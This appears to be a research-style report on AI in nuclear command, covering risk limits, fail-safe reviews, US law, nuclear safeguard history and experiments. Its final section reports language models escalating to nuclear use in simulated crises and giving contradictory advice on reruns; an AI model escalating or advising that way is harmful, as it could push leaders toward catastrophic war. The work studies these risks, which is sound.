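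The idea comes from civil nuclear power. American regulators originally told reactor operators which safety features to install, without calculating how likely any particular accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to estimate those probabilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended the method after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 the commission had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. It explains the approach with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, though the designer can choose between a rip-cord and an automatic device.

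Saltini and Pan's example limit is only ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, although a nuclear war would be far worse than a reactor accident. If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met the limit, the combined chance would be about 1 in 1.1 million a year. Such a limit would also be a new kind of rule for nuclear forces. After a workshop of fifty specialists, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) noted in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that there were no common standards for NC3 performance.

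To find out whether a system meets the limit, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan give the example of an AI that hallucinates an attack. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may check the original readings. If both fail, the false threat passes up the chain and shapes the recommended response. Their example has no figures, but invented ones show how the method works:

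1. The software invents a convincing attack once in ten years (0.1 a year).
2. Backup systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100.
3. Operators fail to catch it 1 time in 20.
4. A leader who receives the resulting advice orders a launch 1 time in 100.

Multiplying these figures gives 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million a year. That is five times the limit, from a single type of fault. If automation bias leads operators to miss half of the errors instead of one in 20, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000. The state would then have to strengthen the checks or take the software out of early warning. The figure for each step must also allow for common causes, since an error that gets past the backup is more likely than most to get past the operators.

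No test could confirm that a system meets such a limit. If an event has not happened in *n* years, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its annual probability is below roughly 3/*n*. From some 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch, they can therefore conclude only that the risk is below about 4% a year. Confirming an annual risk below 1 in 10 million this way would take 30 million years without a launch. Analysts instead have to estimate the probability of each step that could lead to a launch and multiply these estimates, so they depend on simulated crises and on guesses about how frightened people behave.

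Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, which is why reactor regulators still require layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. They also accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk, but argue that trying to would still expose how little a promise of human control guarantees. Event trees are probably more useful for comparing designs than for certifying them. An analyst who cannot say whether a system's risk is one in a million or one in a thousand may still be able to show that running both sensors through one model makes the risk much higher.

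### Fail-safe reviews

The people who run a system may not be the best at finding its weaknesses. A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a state's nuclear weapons and related systems to find ways that accident, error or unauthorized action could lead to the weapons' use. It can cover nearly every route to escalation that starts inside the state's own forces.

The United States has carried out several such reviews. In 1990 a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell recommended to the U.S. Congress that the Defense and Energy Departments set up joint "red teams" to challenge the design and handling of every nuclear weapon. If a team could not settle a disagreement with the designers, it could take it as high as the two secretaries. Around the same time Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead a committee on nuclear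 command and control. Its mandate covered both preventing unauthorized use and ensuring that authorized orders would be carried out reliably, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington.

NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* credits Kirkpatrick's committee with improvements that the government later made. Most of the committee's recommendations remain secret, so outsiders cannot check how many the government adopted or whether they helped. No similar review followed for three decades. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that Congress ordered the next one in its defence act for 2022, and that it finished in 2024 with a briefing to Congress. NTI had campaigned for that review and has since held workshops on fail-safe reviews with experts and officials from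 China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan.

AI makes the reviewers' job harder. In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately, but that neither assumption may hold for AI. Commercial firms now lead AI development, and few of their engineers understand nuclear operations. A review every thirty years would also be useless for software that its makers replace every few months.

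Reviewers cannot read a modern AI model either, because what it has learned is stored in a vast set of numbers. Lin explains that people generally cannot recover comprehensible rules from those numbers. Research into how models reach their outputs, known as interpretability, may help, but Guerra notes that the best techniques need extra computing and time and still do not reliably predict hallucinations.

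This objection is serious when a leader has only a model's output to rely on. In other cases, reviewers can examine the systems around the model. They can switch the model off to see whether the warning centre still works, feed it false data, or trace which other systems depend on it. The Arms Control Association also proposes independent audits and regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. Congress has taken a small step in this direction by including a framework for assessing and overseeing the Pentagon's AI models in the defence act for 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the framework among the act's notable provisions.

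### Human control in American law

Congress has so far written human control into law as a principle. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws. Those safeguards include checks that an order is genuine and a requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Because the section sets out a policy and uses the word "should", it guides officials more than it restrains them.

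The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the act for 2027, completed in June 2026, would go further. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For autonomous weapons and military AI more broadly, it would require ways for human operators to intervene, records of how software selected targets, and a register of failures and near misses. The register might be the most useful of these for nuclear safety, because near misses are far more common than disasters and would give analysts some real data for their event trees.

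But the draft would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft also assigns testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the House had passed its version of the defence act, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee.

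Guerra considers a statute essential but insufficient, and thinks the United States could use one to show restraint to China without first settling their dispute over Taiwan. A foreign government can read a law more easily than a classified directive. But a law is limited as proof of restraint, because that government cannot see whether the armed forces obey it, and a later Congress can repeal it.

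### Training and launch posture

Armed forces can also train people to question the output of AI systems. *AI In The Line Of Fire* recommends focused training and greater transparency to counter over-reliance on AI and related errors such as groupthink. In practice, instructors might run exercises in which the software gives wrong answers with high confidence, or have officers write down their own assessment before they see the machine's. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that Petrov could dismiss the warning on his console because he understood how the satellites worked and knew that they could fail. An officer who uses an opaque model lacks that knowledge, and training can only partly make up for it. Training can also make operators too distrustful, and Saltini and Pan point out that those who distrust a system entirely may hesitate when a warning is real.

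Changing launch posture works even if the software, sensors and training all fail. Waiting for a nuclear detonation before ordering retaliation removes the last step in the event tree above, so a false warning cannot by itself lead to a launch. In his Cold War-era book *Strategic command and control*, Blair set a long-term goal of delaying any retaliatory strike by at least 24 hours. Lin observes that eliminating silo missiles would have a similar effect, because nobody would need to launch them on warning, but he takes no position on whether to eliminate them.

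A state that waits to retaliate until an attack has landed may lose its silo missiles, and perhaps its capital, so it needs a second-strike capability and a command system that still works afterward. Otherwise a rival might conclude that a large enough first strike would go unanswered, which is the danger that worries Lowther and McGiffin. For the United States, which has missile submarines, waiting would do more than any other measure to reduce the risk from false warnings.

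Congress is an obstacle to the more drastic version. Every year since fiscal 2017 it has forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 land-based missiles, and the defense authorization act for 2026 writes this minimum into permanent US law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. A president could still decide not to launch the missiles until the facts were clear.

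### Limits set by AI suppliers

Private companies build the most capable models, so they could refuse to let armed forces use them for certain purposes. A company might write the limit into its contract or train the model to decline the task. If a company banned nuclear targeting, for instance, its model would not be used to prepare the plans from which a president chooses.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows that such a limit may achieve little. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the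 full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. By that reasoning, a supplier can be excluded for having the technical control it would need to enforce a limit. In August, however, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That ruling may protect a firm that objects in public, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to accept the firm's terms.

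The dispute did not concern nuclear launch, where the American government already says it wants human control, so a supplier's ban on AI launch decisions would probably meet little resistance but would also change little. Limits on targeting or warning software could matter more, but the Pentagon has a motive to refuse them and other companies to turn to. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised to put the world's leading AI models on every classified network in the department.

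A supplier may also be unable to tell whether customers are respecting its limits. During the war on Iran in 2026, the Pentagon's Maven targeting system reportedly ran on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the company did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit an Iranian school, according to The Next Web.

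## Have safeguards built into nuclear forces worked before?

Nuclear forces have relied on locks, two-person checks, safer warheads and independent sensors for about half a century or more. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident or without authorization, which is the best evidence for design safeguards. But many of these safeguards arrived years after engineers first asked for them, often because commanders feared that a safer weapon might not work in war.

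Their fear had some basis. The always/never standard, a phrase from the political scientist Peter Feaver, requires commanders "to do the impossible", as Scott Sagan puts it in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. For example, the W47, a warhead for American submarine missiles, had a wire in its core that absorbed neutrons, preventing a nuclear explosion until a mechanism pulled the wire out. After long storage, the wire tended to break as it was pulled. For a time, much of the submarine fleet carried defective warheads, according to a survey of weapon controls that the computer scientist Steven Bellovin maintains at Columbia University. The warheads were very safe, but many might have failed if a president had ordered their use.

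Making retaliation more certain can also make unauthorized use more likely. American officials knew that a few Soviet weapons could kill the leadership and cut its communications with the nuclear forces. Successive presidents therefore gave senior officers conditional authority to launch, as Blair (2014) recounts. This made an attack on Washington less likely to prevent retaliation, but it also meant that more people could have started a nuclear war.

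### Coded locks and the two-person rule

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The earliest were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Later electronic versions take six- or twelve-digit codes and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers also buried the locks deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass one would leave the weapon useless.

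The locks were originally meant for American weapons on allied soil. Around 1960 an inspection team visited a German airfield and found a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry told the team he would shoot the pilot to stop an unauthorized takeoff, but Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

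President John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units. An attached memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, in order of difficulty:

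- stopping a psychotic individual
- meeting the legal requirements for American control
- preventing unauthorized use by troops in a crisis or battle
- making a stolen weapon useless

Wiesner thought the available locks would work well against a disturbed individual and deter unauthorized use by troops, but they could not yet make a stolen weapon useless. He expected the programme to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

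Fitting nuclear weapons with combination locks took until about 1976. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no device could improve both safety and readiness. Wiesner answered that headquarters could always release the combination to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the old readiness along with the old danger. According to Bellovin, officers eventually accepted the locks because they could then scatter weapons during a crisis, out of reach of an attack, without losing control of them. But when two NATO members, probably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, some of their commanders wanted the tactical weapons, and the defense secretary discovered that many of these still had no locks.

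The Navy did not put the locks on its weapons at sea, because a submarine was unlikely to be captured and might not receive a code by radio. The Navy relied instead on a procedure that involved several keys and most of the crew, and later added a coded control system.

A popular story holds that the launch code for American land-based missiles was 00000000 for years. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for its Minuteman missiles in August 1963. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, cites a 1973 manual under which the code switches stayed at eight zeros, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. But the Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

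Blair has the better evidence, because the Air Force's denial does not account for the new panels it installed in 1977, which, unlike the old ones, required a code from higher command. But the popular version is misleading because, as Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000*, the zeros belonged to launch-control equipment, not to a lock inside the warhead. The crews also still had to turn their launch keys.

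The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, so that each person can stop the other from misusing them. Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, had a version of the rule by 1959. In 1961 Sandia, the laboratory that engineers many of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, recommended such a rule for nuclear weapons generally. Engineers built the rule into bombers by adding a second cockpit switch, so that another crew member had to confirm a weapon's release.

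In the missile bunkers, the two-person rule depended on discipline, and Blair reports that crews regularly broke it by sleeping on duty. In the 1970s, Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews and letting one officer nap during a shift. It needed a substitute for the second officer's watch, so the missiles got real codes. The rule has never applied to the president, who can order a launch alone.

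### Safety inside the warhead

In early bombs, the crew kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until shortly before use, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which came fully assembled and could be readied for use faster. The Joint Chiefs called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor". But a 1959 Sandia study described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

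On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. The breakup pulled out one bomb's safety pins, as a crew would have done before an attack. The bomb's parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the usual arming steps as it fell. It did not explode, because the crew's arming switch was still set to "safe". The second bomb's parachute failed, so its battery never started. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts needed for a detonation.

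Neither bomb was armed as it fell, although The Independent has reported that both were. The switch on the first bomb worked as designed, but it was the only remaining safeguard against an explosion, and the impact on the second bomb showed how easily a crash could move such a switch. A Sandia safety official later called it a simple, vulnerable switch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

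Sandia's engineers later developed a design that depends much less on any one part. They enclosed the components that set off the warhead in a barrier that lets power through only at devices called strong links. One strong link closes when it receives a distinctive signal that a crew member must deliberately send. The other closes only when sensors detect the motion of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration. The barrier also encloses weak links, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak links should fail before the strong links, leaving the warhead inoperable.

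Tests suggest that a single strong link will fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. Two links together meet the American safety requirement of 1 in a million if they fail independently, which is why they respond to different things.

The armed forces took a long time to accept that their older weapons were unsafe. When Sandia proposed sensors to prevent handling errors, its staff nicknamed them "goofproofers". Air Force officers took offense and replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974 a Sandia vice president wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed repair or retirement. The response was "mostly delaying actions", according to an internal history published by the National Security Archive (2022). Some officials were furious when Sandia showed them a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle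 in 1979. At the end of 1990, after pressure from Congress and an exposé in the *Washington Post*, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned one type of nuclear missile from bombers on peacetime alert.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Early-warning radars went into service around 1960, and one in Greenland soon mistook echoes from the moon for a missile attack. Infrared satellites followed about a decade later, which let operators check one kind of sensor against the other. This safeguard probably met less resistance than the locks because it also helped readiness. The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack, compared with about 15 from the radars.

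Officers used the second check often. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War?* reports that between January 1979 and June 1980 officers held 3,703 routine conferences about what was on their displays, 148 about possible attacks and five to assess a threat. No alarm ever led to a missile attack conference, the highest level.

On 9 November 1979, screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway", according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the alert ended because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything.

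Software was simulating an attack as a test when its output "inexplicably" reached the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers had incorrectly reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The same account says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was a minute from waking President Jimmy Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. But Kimball (2019) says Brzezinski got the call in June 1980, so it is uncertain which alarm he was responding to.

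The 1980 alarms had a different cause, which Defense Secretary Harold Brown described to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). A small NORAD computer prepared warning messages for other command centres. It should have sent only zeros when there was no attack, but it began inserting random twos. On 3 June SAC's display showed two missiles, then 200. Within two minutes bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display also showed missiles, and at one point it showed 220 as having already landed.

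NORAD's staff knew almost at once that something was wrong, because their own screen, which received data by another route, showed no attack, and the satellites and radars had reported nothing. Technicians changed the program to catch a repeat of the error. Three days later the error happened again, the fix failed to identify it immediately, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and the command centres began keeping voice lines open so that they could compare displays.

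The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though engineers could not get it to fail again in tests. The more serious flaw was that one computer could send false attack data to several command centres. Data arriving by separate routes exposed the error. An AI tool that merged every source could remove that protection.

Experts disagree about how close the false alarms came to causing a war. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings Nearly Led to War* uses a Senate committee's investigation to argue that they never came close. Sagan replies to such reassurance that officers might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if there had been a crisis. Both could be right, because the safeguards held comfortably in peacetime but nobody knows how they would have done in worse conditions.

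### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose caution inspired the default-to-delay proposal, is often credited with preventing a nuclear war on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites had falsely detected American missile launches, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. It took courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the data.

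But Petrov could not have launched anything. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) explains that his job was to report the alarm to a higher centre, which would have compared it with data from other sensors. The satellites had only just entered service, and the Soviet command did not yet use them in its decisions. There were several layers of command above him, and Soviet forces planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing. A mistaken report from him would probably have led, at worst, to a higher state of readiness.

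The PIR Center article goes too far in calling the night of the 1983 Soviet false alarm a routine moment, since the alarm was convincing and reached an operational warning centre. Su and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the danger of relying on immature automation. Petrov's judgment helped, but so did the radars, the chain of command and a launch posture that did not depend on warning and so would have worked even if he had believed the alarm.

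On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a submarine-launched missile. It was a research rocket sent to study the northern lights. Norway had given Russia advance notice, but the message never reached the radar crews. The warning went to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated before trackers established that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

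There is little public evidence that Boris Yeltsin considered ordering a strike during the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, although popular accounts put him minutes from doing so. A single rocket would have been an odd way to start a war at a time of fairly good relations. Russia's own bureaucracy had the right information but failed to pass it on, and continued tracking of the rocket corrected the mistake.

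### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also used automation to make retaliation more certain. Its leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave an order. American presidents had handled the same problem by delegating authority to officers. In the 1980s Soviet engineers developed Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

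It is uncertain whether the crew had a real choice. Ford's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) describes Perimeter as apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal automatically. The National Security Archive calls it semi-automatic, with people in the bunker sending the final command. The semi-automatic version seems more likely because it explains why there was a crew, but only Russian documents could settle the matter. Ford believes the system is still in service.

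People also disagree about whether Perimeter made war less likely. By assuring Soviet leaders of retaliation, it may have given them time for the kind of check that caught the false alarms. Blair was uneasy because it left launch orders to a few people and relied on so much automation. The favourable view is reasonable as long as the sensors and communications work. If a natural disaster or technical fault cut off the leadership while the sensors wrongly reported explosions, the bunker crew would be the last safeguard and would have very little information.

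### Sharing the locks

A country that locks its own nuclear weapons is still at risk from other countries' unlocked ones, so the United States has sometimes tried to help other nuclear states secure theirs. From the early 1970s, American scientists secretly advised France through "negative guidance". The French described what they were trying, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track without giving them a design.

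Pakistan received less help with its warheads. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on securing Pakistan's arsenal since 2001, but had decided that legal restrictions prevented it from sharing permissive action links. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not a recognised power. A modern lock is also hard to share without revealing secrets about the warhead around it. Pakistan itself objected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable its weapons.

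Better locks might not always reduce the danger. American officers accepted them partly because they made it safer to disperse weapons in a crisis. A country that stores its warheads separately from its missiles might start keeping the warheads mounted once it had good locks, and so give up that simpler safeguard.

### Good design or good luck?

Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses the history of American nuclear forces to compare two theories of accidents. In high-reliability theory, an organisation can run dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, install backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. In normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, small failures in a complicated system with little slack will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, and each added safety device is another part that can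 interact with the rest.

Sagan found so many near misses in nuclear forces that he favoured Perrow's theory, even though the forces' money, discipline and strong motive to avoid accidents should have made them a good case for the optimists. He also argued that officials learned too little from these incidents because they preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician rather than the design of the warning system.

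Near misses cannot easily decide between the theories. At Goldsboro an optimist can say that the switch worked, and a pessimist that only the switch worked. The absence of an accidental detonation does not help much more. Suppose the optimists think the annual chance of one is 1 in 1,000, and the pessimists think it is 1 in 100. The chance of 80 years without an accident is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, where *p* is the annual risk:

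| Annual chance of an accidental detonation (illustrative) | Chance of none in 80 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 92% |
| 1 in 100 | about 45% |
| 1 in 20 | about 2% |

The clean record is strong evidence against a risk as high as 1 in 20. But that record is only about twice as likely under the optimists' figure as under the pessimists', so someone who initially favoured the pessimists has little reason to switch.

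Historians who study nuclear close calls also reach opposite conclusions. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge were nearly always careful. Chatham House instead credits luck and individuals who sometimes disobeyed instructions. Bennett points out that secrecy leaves every list of close calls incomplete, so the known cases give only a minimum estimate of the risk.

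Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that supporters of normal accident theory and high reliability theory have talked past each other, partly because they fail to distinguish reliability from safety. In nuclear weapons, the two can conflict. The W47 was safe because it was unreliable, and the danger at Goldsboro arose because the first bomb went through its arming steps reliably.

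The cases are more useful for judging whether organisations learn, and the evidence on that is mixed. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, so it had learned something. Yet its first repair that June failed within three days, and the safety problems that Sandia raised in 1974 were still causing trouble in 1990. Many improvements came from people who did not command the weapons. Congress pressed for better control in Europe, and Sandia's engineers exposed the unsafe warheads. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with its circuits and launch it. The Navy proposed a modest fix, but Richard Shay, a civilian official at the Atomic Energy Commission, rejected it, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes to the fleet.

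## Do human oversight and model safeguards reduce escalation in tests?

For AI, governments and companies rely mostly on a person checking the machine and on developers training the model to behave well. Both seem to help, but how much depends heavily on the task, the wording and the time allowed. The evidence on these newer safeguards comes mainly from experiments and war games, whereas nuclear locks and independent sensors have records going back decades.

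### How often people accept wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

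People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background may therefore make people rely on AI more than having very little or a lot. These rates measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer was sometimes correct.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In easier trials where the AI contradicted the participant, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both figures understate how often people follow the AI when it is wrong, because they include trials in which it was right. When the AI was wrong, the study's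 statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

The event tree above used a guess that operators miss 1 error in 20, which gave a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. Replacing that guess with the cadets' rate raises the risk to about 1 in 1.2 million, and using the public's rate raises it to about 1 in 550,000. A real warning officer could do better or worse than either group. Officers know their equipment far better than a cadet knows aircraft silhouettes, but the participants had the advantage of settling on their own answer before they saw the machine's.

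Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the researchers did not assign anyone to training and the two groups took the test three years apart. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Advisers described this way were no more accurate than the others, although trusting a well-tested adviser is sensible in ordinary life. An exaggerated test record could therefore lead even a well-trained officer to accept an error.

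Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified it as civilian. Distrust of nuclear warning software is useful when the software wrongly reports an attack, but it is dangerous when the software correctly identifies a false alarm.

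The experiment did not test whether people overlook a danger because the software raises no alert. It also could not reproduce years of working with a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Good warning software would be consistently accurate, so its rare mistakes may be the hardest to catch.

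### Expert teams with an AI-enabled weapon

For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a war game with 214 national-security specialists in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a confrontation near Taiwan between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats, and recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training.

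Neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, though careful overseers should have put tighter limits on a less accurate weapon or a poorly trained crew. With only about 12 teams for each combination, however, the game could easily have missed a modest effect. In the second round, after the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, the teams' responses did depend on whether China escalated.

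### The school in Minab

American and Israeli forces went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon's Maven system, built by Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know how much the software contributed.

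Palantir and the officials could both be right, Palantir about the software and the officials about over-reliance. If a database lists a school as a military building, a program can process the entry correctly and pass the mistake to a person who has no time to check it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though many people can review targets at once and planners may have picked some weeks earlier.

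Maven also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

### Models in charge of a nuclear crisis

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues began the current research on models in crises with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that all five models escalated. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive, and it was the only one that had not been trained to give answers that people rate highly. This was an early sign that such training encourages restraint.

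In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Simulated accidents occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

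In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher. Some of the higher levels are threats rather than attacks, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be lower.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
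| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule turned a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other into all-out war. In a real crisis, too, a leader who stops just short of all-out war leaves little room for accidents or mistakes.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that safety training raised the model's threshold for escalation but did not make it absolute. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result is still worrying, because decisions about nuclear use normally have a deadline of a few minutes.

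In Payne's game, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, though models did sometimes reduce the violence. The models may have been following the game's incentives, since the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Nazir and Imtiaz therefore go too far when they take Payne's results as proof that AI systems do not observe the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

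### The same question five times

A staff officer is more likely to ask a model for advice than to put it in charge of a country. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this advisory use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios in which real countries were the decision-makers, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

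Repetition could account for a good part of the gap between these results and Payne's, but not all of it. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42% of prompts. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

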